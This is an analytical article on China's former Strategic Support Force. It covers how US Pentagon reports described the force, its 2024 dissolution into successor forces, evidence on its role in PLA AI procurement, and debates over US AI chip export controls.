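# China's Strategic Support Force in US threat assessments and AI policy debates

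## What the Strategic Support Force was and how the Pentagon described it

The Strategic Support Force (SSF) was the branch of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), that held its space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units. It existed from 31 December 2015 to 19 April 2024 and took orders directly from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body under Xi Jinping that commands the PLA. The Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force have since taken over its work.

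The main official US account of the SSF is in the Defense Department's annual report to Congress on China's military (the "Pentagon China report").

### The Pentagon China report

Congress asked for the report in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000. Section 1202 requires the Secretary of Defense to describe, in classified and unclassified versions, the direction of Chinese military technology, China's security and military strategy, and the organisations and operational concepts that support it, looking 20 years ahead. The report must also cover American contacts with the Chinese military. The section states no motive, but its list of subjects suggests that Congress wanted a regular forecast of Chinese military power. A new branch of the PLA is the kind of organisation the report must cover.

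The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's civilian leadership, issues the report. Most people call it the China Military Power Report, and officials use that name too. The Department of Defense announced the 2024 edition on 18 December 2024 on a web page titled *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) belongs to the same series, under the department's new name. Each edition mainly covers the previous year, so the 2021 text stops at the end of 2020.

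### Why China created the force and how it worked

In late 2015 the Central Military Commission began a sweeping reorganisation of the PLA. The 2021 edition of the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* explains how the SSF fitted into it. The Commission wanted its strategic space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units in one organisation. Chinese officers were apparently worried that their cyber capabilities lagged behind those of the United States. China's leaders also believed that to take and hold the initiative in a war, a military must achieve "information dominance" and deny its enemy the use of radio and radar frequencies.

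There was also a bureaucratic reason for creating the SSF. Under the old structure, these units had trouble coordinating and sharing information because they had developed in different parts of the PLA. The psychological warfare unit, 311 Base, came from the General Political Department, and two of the research institutes that joined the SSF came from the General Staff Department.

The PLA gives grades to its organisations as well as ranks to its officers. The SSF held the same grade as the five theater commands, the regional headquarters that would direct a war. Its two main departments were one grade lower. The SSF's job was to supply the theater commands and all the other services with information from space, computer networks and sensors on the ground, and it had no region of its own to defend. The Department of Defense thought the SSF might report to the theater commands instead of the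 Commission in wartime.

The Network Systems Department handled what the Pentagon calls information warfare, which covers cyber warfare, electronic warfare (such as jamming), psychological warfare and "technical reconnaissance", roughly the interception of signals and data. It ran five technical reconnaissance bases, one for each theater command, along with several signals intelligence bureaus and research institutes. Its intelligence gave the theater commands a shared picture that scattered units could all use. PLA writers had wanted cyber and electronic warfare in one organization since the early 2000s, and the Pentagon considered this merger a crucial step. 311 Base, which had been moved into the department, worked on the "Three Warfares", the PLA's name for psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Its aims included weakening an enemy's will and shaping how foreign publics see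 a conflict.

The Space Systems Department had at least eight bases and ran nearly all of the PLA's space operations: launching satellites, tracking and controlling them, monitoring objects in orbit, and space warfare. The SSF also operated ground stations in Namibia, Pakistan and Argentina, and a small fleet of Yuan Wang-class ships that track satellites and long-range missiles in flight. Chinese planners expected space to matter because satellites guide long-range precision strikes and because an enemy without satellites loses much of its surveillance and communications.

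### The SSF in the editions of 2016 to 2023

The early editions contain little about the SSF. In 2016 the Pentagon wrote fewer than 30 words about it, unsurprisingly for a force only a few months old. In the 2017 edition, the Pentagon suggested that the SSF might be a first step towards a single cyber force that combined reconnaissance, attack and defence.

Judging by the Pentagon's later text, that guess was perhaps two-thirds right. The Network Systems Department did combine cyber warfare and reconnaissance, but network defence seems to have gone elsewhere. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2024) attributes it to a separate Information Communication Base within the SSF, which also managed the PLA's communications networks. The 2021 section on the SSF doesn't mention this base.

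The description of the SSF had settled by 2021, when that year's summary called it a "theater command-level organization" that centralised the PLA's strategic space, cyber, electronic, information, communications and psychological warfare missions. The 2022 and 2023 editions repeat this description, with "cyberspace" in place of "cyber", and the 2024 edition puts it in the past tense. Such repetition is normal in an annual report, but it means that citing three editions for the SSF's missions amounts to citing the same assessment three times.

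In 2021 the Pentagon described 311 Base as the only publicly known PLA organisation that performs psychological warfare. The 2024 edition uses almost the same sentence to describe the whole department, so someone who read only that edition would not learn that the public evidence pointed to a single base.

The Pentagon's descriptions of SSF exercises did become somewhat more detailed. In 2021 it reported that the SSF had practised setting up command posts and communications for the theater commands in 2019 and 2020. By 2024 it had added reconnaissance from satellites and ground sensors, and jamming to make other units' training more realistic. It thought the SSF had likely also supported air, naval and missile exercises, including practice for precision strikes, throughout 2023, the force's last full year.

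### The dissolution of April 2024 and the successor forces

On 19 April 2024 Beijing announced the end of the SSF. The Space Systems Department and the Network Systems Department, also called the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, came directly under the Central Military Commission. Beijing also created one new force, the Information Support Force, to run the military's networks and communications. Its first commander, Lieutenant General Bi Yi, had been deputy commander of the SSF, and its political commissar, General Li Wei, had held the same post in the SSF.

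All three successors have the grade that the SSF's departments had, one step below the theater commands. The Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force therefore gained no rank from the change, but they now answer directly to the Commission instead of to the SSF's headquarters. The Joint Logistic Support Force, which handles supply and transport for the whole PLA, has the same grade and also answers directly to the Commission.

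The Pentagon has now described the division of work twice:

| Successor force | Predecessor in the SSF | Tasks in the 2024 edition | Tasks in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Force | Space Systems Department | Launches, satellite tracking and control, space surveillance, space and counterspace operations | Space situational awareness, missile early warning, support for most of China's national satellites |
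| Cyberspace Force | Network Systems Department | Cyber, electronic and psychological warfare, technical reconnaissance | The same, plus influence operations |
| Information Support Force | None named; the Information Communication Base did similar work | Network information systems, communications for the whole PLA | The same, plus, in one passage, the central collection and management of technical intelligence |

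The last cell is puzzling because the Department of War attributes much the same intelligence work to two forces. In its chapter on PLA capabilities, it wrote that the Cyberspace Force "retains" technical reconnaissance, and it described the Information Support Force as a manager of networks and communications. In the chapter on Taiwan, it wrote that the Information Support Force is responsible for "centralizing technical intelligence collection and management" and for strategic intelligence support to the theater commands.

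One possible explanation is that the Cyberspace Force runs the listening posts and the Information Support Force stores what they gather and passes it on. Intelligence units may also have changed hands in 2024, or different offices may have drafted the two chapters without comparing them. The Pentagon defines neither term and does not mention the overlap. The passage about Taiwan looks like the exception, since the 2024 edition also left the technical reconnaissance bases, and intelligence support to the theater commands, with the Cyberspace Force. Until the Pentagon clarifies this, it would be unwise to base an argument on which successor force collects the PLA's signals intelligence.

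Beijing's reasons for the change are also open to dispute. The Department of Defense acknowledged that the Commission had published no detailed explanation, then offered its own. It said the decision to close the SSF after only eight years "reveals compelling concerns over its contribution to joint operational effectiveness", along with severely inefficient management and leadership. The text gives little support for this strong wording beyond the force's short life and some trouble in its leadership. The SSF's commander, General Ju Qiansheng, lost his post in 2023, and the Pentagon could identify no replacement before the force was closed.

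Within weeks of the announcement, two articles in China Brief, the newsletter of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, offered less dramatic explanations. *Planned Obsolescence* (2024) argued that the SSF was probably meant to be temporary, housing scattered space, cyber and information units until they had grown enough to stand alone. In *A Disturbance in the Force*, Dahm (2024) interpreted the new Information Support Force as a continuation of the PLA's heavy emphasis on controlling information in battle. None of these explanations comes from the Chinese officials who made the decision. There is more agreement about what happened to the units. China Brief expected the successors to keep the SSF's units, capabilities and missions, and the Pentagon's lists of tasks mostly support this.

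A year later, the Department of War took a milder tone, writing that the PLA dissolved the SSF to improve its "information network warfare capabilities", meet the requirements of modern warfare and further develop joint operations. In its passages on Taiwan, however, the department judged that the PLA's cyber and other non-kinetic forces (those that jam, hack or deceive rather than physically destroy) "probably are still contending with organizational challenges" after the change. It expected China to have some difficulty using cyber capabilities in a war over the island because the PLA lacks combat experience and has not fully integrated cyber into joint operations.

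These statements are compatible, because one describes what the PLA wanted and the other describes conditions after the reorganisation. Most large reorganisations make an institution worse at its job before they make it better. But the Pentagon names no source for the aim and gives no example of the challenges, so a reader cannot tell whether the successor forces have ordinary early problems or something more serious.

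### Informatization, intelligentization and AI

All these reports use two PLA terms, informatization and intelligentization. Informatization means building the armed forces around networks, sensors and data. Intelligentization, the next stage, means adding AI and autonomy to weapons, command and analysis. Mechanization, the acquisition of modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, comes before both. In November 2020, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said it was generally complete. The stages overlap, and the PLA's goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together.

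In the 2024 edition, the Department of Defense defined "intelligentized warfare" as the greater use of AI, big data, quantum computing and similar technologies at every level of warfare, from strategy to tactics. The Department of War added in 2025 that Chinese strategists expect this shift to bring the next revolution in military affairs, and that the PLA was still working out the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for it.

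The SSF's known duties belonged mostly to informatization, a term that refers to sensors and networks such as the force's satellites, listening posts and communications lines. The Pentagon did not describe the SSF as using AI, though the force quite possibly did, since AI would be a natural tool for processing the data these systems produced. Neither the 2021 section on the SSF nor the 2024 edition's section on the former SSF mentions AI. The closest term in the 2021 section is "big data", which is listed between cryptology and information attack and defence among the subjects at the force's universities and research institutes. When the Pentagon defined intelligentized warfare in those years, it wrote about the PLA as a whole.

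The 2025 edition has much more on AI and follows the same pattern. The Department of War listed Chinese investment in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. It named large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as useful for writing code in cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring false content to its audience. It also described the PLA's core operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which relies on networked sensors, big data and AI to find weak points in how US forces operate and strike them quickly.

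Several of these tasks match the duties of the Cyberspace Force, and the networks behind the operational concept sound like the responsibility of the Information Support Force, but the Pentagon does not make the connection. It attributes the AI work to the PLA, to China's defence industry or, for AI in network reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), to "Chinese state-affiliated cyber actors", which could include civilian intelligence officers and contractors as well as soldiers. Anyone who cites these passages as evidence about the SSF or its successors is therefore making an inference.

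### How to read the Pentagon's wording

The Pentagon's annual report on China's military has a classified version and an unclassified one, and only the latter is public. AFP's *Key facts from the Pentagon's annual China military report* (2024) noted that the Pentagon was drawing on intelligence and open-source data, but the published text seldom shows which sentence rests on which. It rarely names its sources. The main named source for the SSF is China's 2019 defence white paper, from which the Pentagon took the slogan that the force was to achieve "big development strides in key areas". Elsewhere the report cites "PLA writings" or "one text" without giving a title or date.

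The analysts grade their confidence instead of giving references. The Department of War wrote that PLA cyber units "almost certainly" maintained and developed attack capabilities in 2024, and that the same forces "probably" had organisational trouble. The first judgement is firmer, but it is hard to say by how much because the glossary of the 2025 edition explains acronyms but doesn't give odds for these words. The analysts also grade their confidence inconsistently. Their 2024 verdict on why the SSF failed includes no "probably", although it is a guess about motives that the Commission never explained.

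The Pentagon's account of General Ju shows that its hedged claims may rest on little evidence. It said he lost his post "probably after mishandling" the February 2023 incident in which a Chinese high-altitude balloon crossed the United States. A few lines later, it said he and the former head of the Aerospace Force "may have been implicated" in corrupt weapons procurement. Both could be true, but they are different explanations for the same dismissal. In the same paragraph of this public account, written eight months after the reorganisation, the Pentagon listed the name of the Cyberspace Force's leader as unknown.

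## Whether the Strategic Support Force led China's military use of AI

The Pentagon did not connect the SSF with AI, but several American researchers did. Nelson and Epstein (2022) wrote in *The PLA’s Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation*, an article for the Washington research institute Brookings, that the force had "something like a mandate to innovate" and seemed to be at the forefront of the PLA's modernisation around technologies like AI. Its data-heavy duties suited AI, and by one count it awarded more contracts for AI equipment than any other PLA service. In March 2024, weeks before China dissolved the force, analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Strategic Support Force* still saw it playing a growing part in China's preparations for AI-era warfare.

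There is some evidence that the SSF led the Chinese military in buying AI, though less than the contract count suggests. There is very little evidence that it led by developing AI for the rest of the military.

### What witnesses told the US-China Commission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a standing body that advises Congress on security and trade with China, heard about the SSF at several hearings. The analyst Elsa Kania testified in February 2017, when the force was just over a year old. In her written testimony, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania, 2017), she predicted that the SSF "will probably field UAVs in support of its electronic warfare mission". She reasoned that it had likely absorbed the former General Staff Department's electronic countermeasures branch, which had bought drones before.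 She could not tell whether another department's reconnaissance drones had also moved to the SSF.

According to Kania, two departments of the Central Military Commission, the Joint Staff Department and the Equipment Development Department, had probably inherited the job of deciding what drones the PLA needed. The Commission also reportedly had its own expert group on "intelligent" unmanned systems. On this account, the SSF was a customer for autonomous machines, and people above it set the direction for them.

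Two other witnesses treated the SSF as a space and cyber force. Costello (2018), in *China's Strategic Support Force*, devoted his whole testimony to it and linked its creation to China's wish to protect its interests in space, cyberspace and distant seas. The analyst Jonathan Ray, in CIRA's *Statement before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, listed the SSF's creation among the main issues for American planners. He also warned that Chinese doctrine favoured network attacks on American space systems early in a conflict.

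Kania testified again on 7 June 2019, at a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing on AI, new materials and new energy, recorded in *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). She told the commissioners that the SSF had orders to pursue innovation in new fields of warfare. That is the most direct support for a leading role, but orders to innovate are weak evidence of one. The Communist Party had an innovation-driven strategy for the whole PLA, so the SSF was hardly the only service with such instructions.

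### A sentence about American forces

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created, published its final report in March 2021. Nelson and Epstein quoted the commission's view that space, cyber and information operations are "particularly well-suited for prioritized integration" of AI in wargames, exercises and experiments, because they involve so much data. They pointed out that the SSF worked in these same domains.

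The original sentence is almost certainly about the American military, since a US commission had no reason to recommend using AI in Chinese wargames. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the commission's summary of its chapter, consists of advice to the US Defense Department, which was to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The summary mentions neither the SSF nor China. In a July 2020 memo, NSCAI (2020) had already urged the department to put AI into "exercises and wargames", nearly the same words.

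Nelson and Epstein's reasoning still partly holds, because if data-heavy work suits AI in one military, it presumably does in another. But the quotation is then a general point about types of military work and doesn't show what the SSF was doing.

NSCAI's most prominent warnings about China concerned the country as a whole and did not identify which part of the PLA was ahead in AI. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* quoted its judgement that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners also concluded that the United States could lose its military technical superiority to China in the same period.

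### The contract count in "Harnessed Lightning"

The best public evidence is *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study by researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. They collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Many of these were requests, which show what a unit wanted, but the researchers concentrated on contract awards, which show what it chose to buy and presumably received.

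The researchers searched 18,354 public awards with usable details for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and found 523 candidates. They then reviewed these by hand and removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as "intelligent welding systems". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

Their definition of AI was broad. It included off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, partly because the notices rarely explain how a product works. Sorting the contracts by use was also difficult. The team checked its labels with Elicit, an AI research assistant, which agreed with 50 percent of them at first and 62 percent after one author revised some. A count made this way is reliable only for large differences.

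An appendix breaks down the purchases of the PLA's five main service branches:

| Service branch, by AI share | AI share | AI-related contracts | All public equipment contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Force | 8.5% | 58 | 682 |
| Rocket Force | 5.8% | 4 | 69 |
| Air Force | 5.0% | 10 | 199 |
| Navy | 4.6% | 51 | 1,102 |
| SSF | 3.9% | 65 | 1,674 |
| All five | 5.0% | 188 | 3,726 |

The SSF awarded the most AI contracts of the five services, but AI made up a smaller share of its contracts than of any other service's. It awarded 45 percent of the services' public contracts but only 35 percent of their AI contracts. The other four services together devoted 6 percent of their contracts to AI, and at that rate the SSF would have awarded about 100 AI contracts instead of 65. It therefore ranks first mostly because it published so many contracts of every kind. Its lead over the Ground Force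 is also only seven contracts, in a study that relied on judgement for 180 exclusions.

The comparison also leaves out most of the buyers. The five services awarded 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts, about a fifth. State-owned defence companies, the theater commands and military research institutes awarded the rest, including 155 of the 343 AI contracts. The SSF awarded more AI contracts than any other service, but its 65 contracts were only 19 percent of the AI contracts in the sample.

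On the other hand, secrecy probably kept the count of 65 SSF AI contracts well below the real number. About a quarter of the 66,207 records were confidential or secret, including more than 2,500 contract awards, and the researchers could not examine their details. The SSF's work included breaking into foreign networks, so it had more to hide than a service buying ordinary equipment. No public notice in the collection mentions 311 Base, the SSF's psychological warfare unit, and Fedasiuk and colleagues thought secrecy was the likely reason. The other services' counts are probably also well below their real numbers, and nobody outside China can compare the hidden contracts.

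### What the SSF bought

Most of the SSF's public AI contracts concerned intelligence and reconnaissance, information warfare or autonomous vehicles. One of the most expensive was a $1.1 million contract for a system that detects images at high altitude, from a company that makes weather radar and satellite imaging equipment. A unit in Xi'an ordered software for modelling the ocean and climate. Another unit bought a drone-borne device that measures how fragments scatter after an explosion, which is useful for judging the damage from a strike.

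The SSF's Information Engineering University awarded contracts for systems to group online opinions by topic, analyse network traffic and give early warning of cyber threats. Other SSF units ordered underwater vehicles, software for processing foreign-language text, and drones and simulators for use around Lhasa in Tibet. Across the whole sample, AI contracts with a known price averaged $240,000. The SSF's purchases were mostly useful tools from outside suppliers that one would expect a large, data-heavy organisation to buy, and they don't show that it was inventing AI for the rest of the PLA.

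The study's conclusion makes the SSF's specialities look more important than its data do. The researchers wrote there that a plurality of the PLA's equipment contracts related to information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, both SSF specialities. Their tally of AI contracts, which is the better guide, has 29 for information and electronic warfare (about 8 percent), compared with 121 for intelligent and autonomous vehicles and 63 for intelligence and reconnaissance.

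The study's estimate of more than $1.6 billion a year in AI spending covers the whole PLA. The researchers began with China's official 2021 defence budget of $209 billion. Equipment took 41 percent of the budget in 2017, the last year with figures, and the same share in 2021 would be about $86 billion. They then assumed that AI's share of this money equalled its 1.9 percent share of the public contracts.

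That last step is shaky because it assumes that AI contracts cost about as much as other contracts, and the sample runs from toilet seats to complete combat drones. The 205 AI contracts with a known price totalled $49 million. (An endnote converts this to 3.5 billion renminbi, which is about ten times too much and evidently a mistake.) Fedasiuk and colleagues called their estimate a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified. But the PLA's biggest conventional programmes are probably missing from the sample too, and they may take up much of the equipment budget. The estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, and the researchers themselves put Chinese military spending on AI in "the low billions" of dollars, but it can't be divided up to give a figure for the SSF.

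### Who developed the PLA's AI

Nelson and Epstein's article opens with the SSF at the forefront of military modernisation and ends by denying it a central role in the PLA's AI innovation. These statements are consistent because using AI is different from developing it. Nelson and Epstein expected the SSF to adopt AI for its own missions and to be a "significant player", but not to become the source of the PLA's AI.

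In support of the first part, they found that at least five of 12 major military AI applications China was developing were integral to the SSF's mission: intelligent satellites, software for intelligence and reconnaissance, automated cyberattack, "cognitive" electronic warfare (jamming and counter-jamming that adapt to the signals they meet) and possibly autonomous vehicles.

The figure of five out of 12 depends partly on how autonomous vehicles are counted. The 12 applications seem to come from an earlier CSET study, which Fedasiuk and colleagues summarise in an endnote. That list reaches 12 only if aerial, surface, undersea and ground vehicles count separately, while Nelson and Epstein treat autonomous vehicles as a single item. Leaving vehicles out would lower their count from five to four, and counting all four kinds would raise it to eight. Nelson and Epstein also left out automated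 cybersecurity, although they discussed how AI could help the SSF defend networks. None of this changes their conclusion much. The SSF had a use for a good part of the list, and so did other services.

Nelson and Epstein wrote that the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science were probably building the PLA's AI for decision support, meaning software that helps commanders choose between courses of action. The theater commands and the Joint Staff Department would make the decisions, and the SSF would feed information into the systems. Nelson and Epstein inferred this from who does what in the PLA and hedged it with "likely". The inference covers only decision-support AI, and they did not show that other bodies developed the SSF's tools for cyber or electronic warfare.

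The procurement records give their view some support even in space, which was supposed to be the SSF's field. In August 2020, the Academy of Military Science awarded a contract for software to simulate intelligent satellites, and institutes of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation ordered automatic control systems for satellites. The SSF did some research of its own. Fedasiuk and colleagues found 2020 papers on adaptive electronic warfare from three units that they attributed to the force, but this doesn't show that the SSF directed AI development for the entire military.

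Part of the Brookings article is out of date. In December 2022, Nelson and Epstein agreed with assessments that earlier estimates of China's AI capabilities were "likely overblown" and thought that much Chinese investment was commercial and not yet very relevant to military missions. By 2025, the Pentagon was describing Chinese military interest in large language models for cyber operations, command and propaganda. Nelson and Epstein's argument about the SSF's place in the PLA rests on the division of work between Chinese institutions, so it doesn't depend on their assessment of China's AI.

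### What the dissolution suggests

If the SSF had been at the centre of the PLA's AI work, closing it would have been strange, or at least risky. The Pentagon's accounts of 2024 and 2025 suggest it was closed either because it was a failed experiment or because the PLA wanted to improve its joint operations.

The second reading fits the known facts better. China removed the SSF's headquarters but kept most of the units and missions below it, which would make sense if it considered them worth keeping.

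*New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research institute, describes the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force as theater-level organisations, one grade higher than the departments they replaced. That would be a promotion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Strategic Support Force failed. But by the Pentagon's grading, they were neither promoted nor demoted.

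The Takshashila Institution also describes the Information Support Force as a new body combining functions of the SSF's intelligence and reconnaissance departments. This description resembles the Pentagon's puzzling passage on Taiwan, in which the force manages technical intelligence. If both are right, the reorganisation put data collection and the networks that carry the data under one command, which would help any AI system that needs both.

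The SSF's successors appear to have inherited the task of innovating too. Defense One's *The future of China's new information support force* (2025) described the new force as a way to build a resilient network and drive innovation in advanced technology, and noted that Xi Jinping visited it in December 2024. Americans had described the SSF in very similar terms several years earlier. The new description deserves the same caution, since a publicised visit from Xi shows that the force matters to him but does not show what its engineers have built.

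Neither reading of the dissolution shows who led on AI, because a badly run headquarters can contain excellent technical units and a sensible reorganisation can break up successful teams. The Pentagon's lists of the successors' tasks don't mention AI, but they describe missions rather than the tools used to carry them out.

### Demand for AI after 2022

More recent procurement records cover the SSF's last months and the first months of its successors. In February 2026 CSET, which also published "Harnessed Lightning", released *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. CSET found that the PLA sought AI "across all domains", including software to improve sensors and combine their data. Some requests were for systems that would use public information to support strategic decisions, and others were for help with tactical decisions such as targeting.

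The emphasis on decisions differs from 2020, when vehicles were the largest category of AI contracts and command and control was one of the smaller ones. Some of the difference may arise because the earlier study counted awards while the later one examined requests, which can include systems that no company is able to deliver. Still, commanders evidently wanted AI that could help them decide. Nelson and Epstein expected the PLA's university and academy to build this kind of AI, with the SSF supplying the information.

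## The Strategic Support Force in arguments over AI chip export controls

The PLA's AI needs chips, and American companies design the most advanced ones. Supporters of export controls argue that PLA units want American AI chips (processors suited to training or running AI models), that these chips improve China's military AI, and that controls can reduce the supply. The SSF is relevant mostly to the first claim. Its units tried to buy American chips, though not always for AI, and the known orders were so small that no export rule was likely to stop them all. The bigger dispute in 2026 is about chips for Chinese civilian companies, whose AI models the PLA then uses.

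### The 97 chips in "Silicon Twist"

Much of the early evidence comes from CSET's 2022 study *Silicon Twist*. The study, which apparently used the same 2020 purchase records as "Harnessed Lightning", found 24 public contracts for 97 AI chips. Some were graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for training AI. Others were chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, or that do only one kind of job. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of the chips. CSET found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei's HiSilicon.

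That is about four chips per contract, enough for a laboratory to train an image classifier but far too few to build a large language model. The real total was surely higher, because secret contracts are missing here too and a contract for a finished AI system need not list its chips.

In its summary of the study, CSET attributes the orders to PLA units and state-owned defence companies and does not single out the SSF. The SSF awarded about 9 percent of the public contracts in "Harnessed Lightning". The same share of the 24 orders would be about two, but that is only a guess.

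### Why a list of banned buyers was not enough

At the time, US controls depended heavily on who the customer was. The Commerce Department's Entity List named foreign organisations to which exports needed a licence, and other rules restricted sales to military users. CSET thought this approach was unlikely to keep AI chips from the PLA, which bought through intermediaries, and compared a crackdown on such vendors to "whack-a-mole". None of the seven vendors in the study was on a US end-user list, and "Harnessed Lightning" had found only 8 percent of the PLA's AI suppliers on US control or sanctions lists.

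The PLA also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could get the chips as ordinary civilian customers. Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from the United States or any other government. Adding the SSF to the Entity List would therefore have changed little.

CSET also considered an embargo on AI chips for China but rejected it because it would alienate partners in the region and could damage the American chip industry. It instead proposed working with allies such as Taiwan and South Korea, where most of these chips are made, on controls based on a chip's technical characteristics.

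The October 2022 controls adopted part of this idea. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a briefing from a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, explains that since 2022 the United States has required a licence for the highest-performance chips and has by default refused it for China. The rule applies according to the chip and the country, so a shell company gains nothing by hiding its customer's name on an application. But refusing licences by default is close to a ban, so for these chips the government had also adopted something like the embargo that CSET had warned against.

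A rule of this kind does not need to name the SSF, and C4ADS describes it without mentioning any branch of the PLA. The order of events also does not show that "Silicon Twist" influenced the rule.

The National Security Commission on AI had given broader advice in March 2021. In the chapter summaries of *The Final Report*, it urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics, rebuild its own chip factories, and protect American technology "without unduly hindering innovation and research". The summaries don't connect this advice with the SSF or any other Chinese unit.

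### What WireScreen found

The PLA remained interested in American chips after the controls took effect. In June 2026, the company WireScreen announced a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), more than 540 of the records name a chip model. Nvidia's A100, which the United States restricted in October 2022, appears in 177. The A800, which Nvidia made to comply with the first controls, appears in 70, and the more powerful H100 appears in 58. Requests for restricted models continued after the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

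WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, including flags for those on the Entity List, so a finding that shell companies supply the PLA also helps promote its product. But Costello, who wrote the study, knows the subject well. He testified about the SSF in 2018 and later worked on cyber policy at the White House. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) reports that the controls caused shortages, failed tenders and higher costs but did not cut the PLA off, which is a more careful conclusion than the announcement's headline.

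WireScreen lists the Cyberspace Force among the buyers. At least three of the purchases under that name date from before April 2024, when the units still belonged to the SSF:

| Date | Buyer | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A unit in Guangdong | Data-processing accelerators worth 780,000 renminbi (about $117,000) |
| Late 2022 | A signals intelligence unit in Nanjing | Four Nvidia workstations, as part of a 2.56 million renminbi construction contract |
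| January 2024 | A cyber unit | Servers with A100-class GPUs, able to run the password-cracking program hashcat |

The first two cases come from The Wire China, a news magazine that reported on the study. They are better evidence about the SSF than anything in the summary of "Silicon Twist", but they show little about AI, because password cracking uses the same hardware without involving AI, and the magazine doesn't explain what the Nanjing unit wanted its workstations for. The purchases do show that units with the SSF's duties had several reasons to want Nvidia chips, and that controls aimed at AI could also hinder ordinary codebreaking.

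WireScreen overstated its case when it wrote that the buyers were operational units, "not academic" ones. The largest contract it found came from the National University of Defense Technology, which ordered a computing cluster of 474 machines for 396 million renminbi (about $55 million). The university has been on the Entity List since 2015, so its order illustrates how little a listing achieves when the seller is a Chinese distributor. Another listed buyer was the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. Neither CSET nor WireScreen mentions an Entity List entry for the SSF itself in its summary.

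The word "acquiring" is also an overstatement. As The Wire China pointed out, the records don't show whether restricted chips ever reached the military. The Guangdong contract went to Sitonholy, then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, and nobody outside China seems to know whether it delivered. The Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation, which makes delivery more plausible but doesn't prove that Sitonholy fulfilled this contract.

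### Requests for H100s and for DeepSeek

CSET returned to the subject in April 2026, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee prepared to discuss new chip restrictions. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, described hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July 2024, another unit wanted time on a supplier's supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

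McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for AI models made by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration" of networks, and another request mentioned "psychological attack". The last two requests fall within the SSF's old duties, but McFaul and Bresnick do not say which force made them.

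Even so, these requests are the best evidence that the chips matter to military AI, because they name both the hardware and the task, but they are still evidence of intentions. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledged that they could not assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips, and they did not measure how much better a military system is with an H100 than with a Chinese chip.

### The case against the controls

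Nvidia rejects the argument that the PLA depends on American chips. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "as silly as it is untrue" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". The spokesperson added that it would make no more sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology than for the American military to depend on Chinese technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has also argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips.

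Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, but part of it is persuasive. Military systems often need few chips, and a government that fears sabotage or a sudden embargo has good reason to avoid foreign ones. McFaul and Bresnick themselves found that many PLA documents require domestic technology, whereas in 2020 CSET had found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. Nvidia's claim has probably become more accurate since then.

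But the PLA may want Nvidia chips even if it doesn't depend on them. In 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for H100s by name, though buying them meant getting around American law. It probably wouldn't have done so if Chinese chips were as good and as easy to get. "A few dozen" may also be too low. WireScreen's announcement doesn't give the number of Nvidia chips in the university's $55 million cluster, but a cluster of that size would ordinarily hold far more.

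Another objection to the controls is that they may help the Chinese chip industry. An essay in Lawfare argues that tighter controls make Chinese firms more dependent on the state's resources and so more willing to follow its priorities. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contains a counterargument: Beijing will subsidise its own chipmakers whether or not the controls are in force, because it knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

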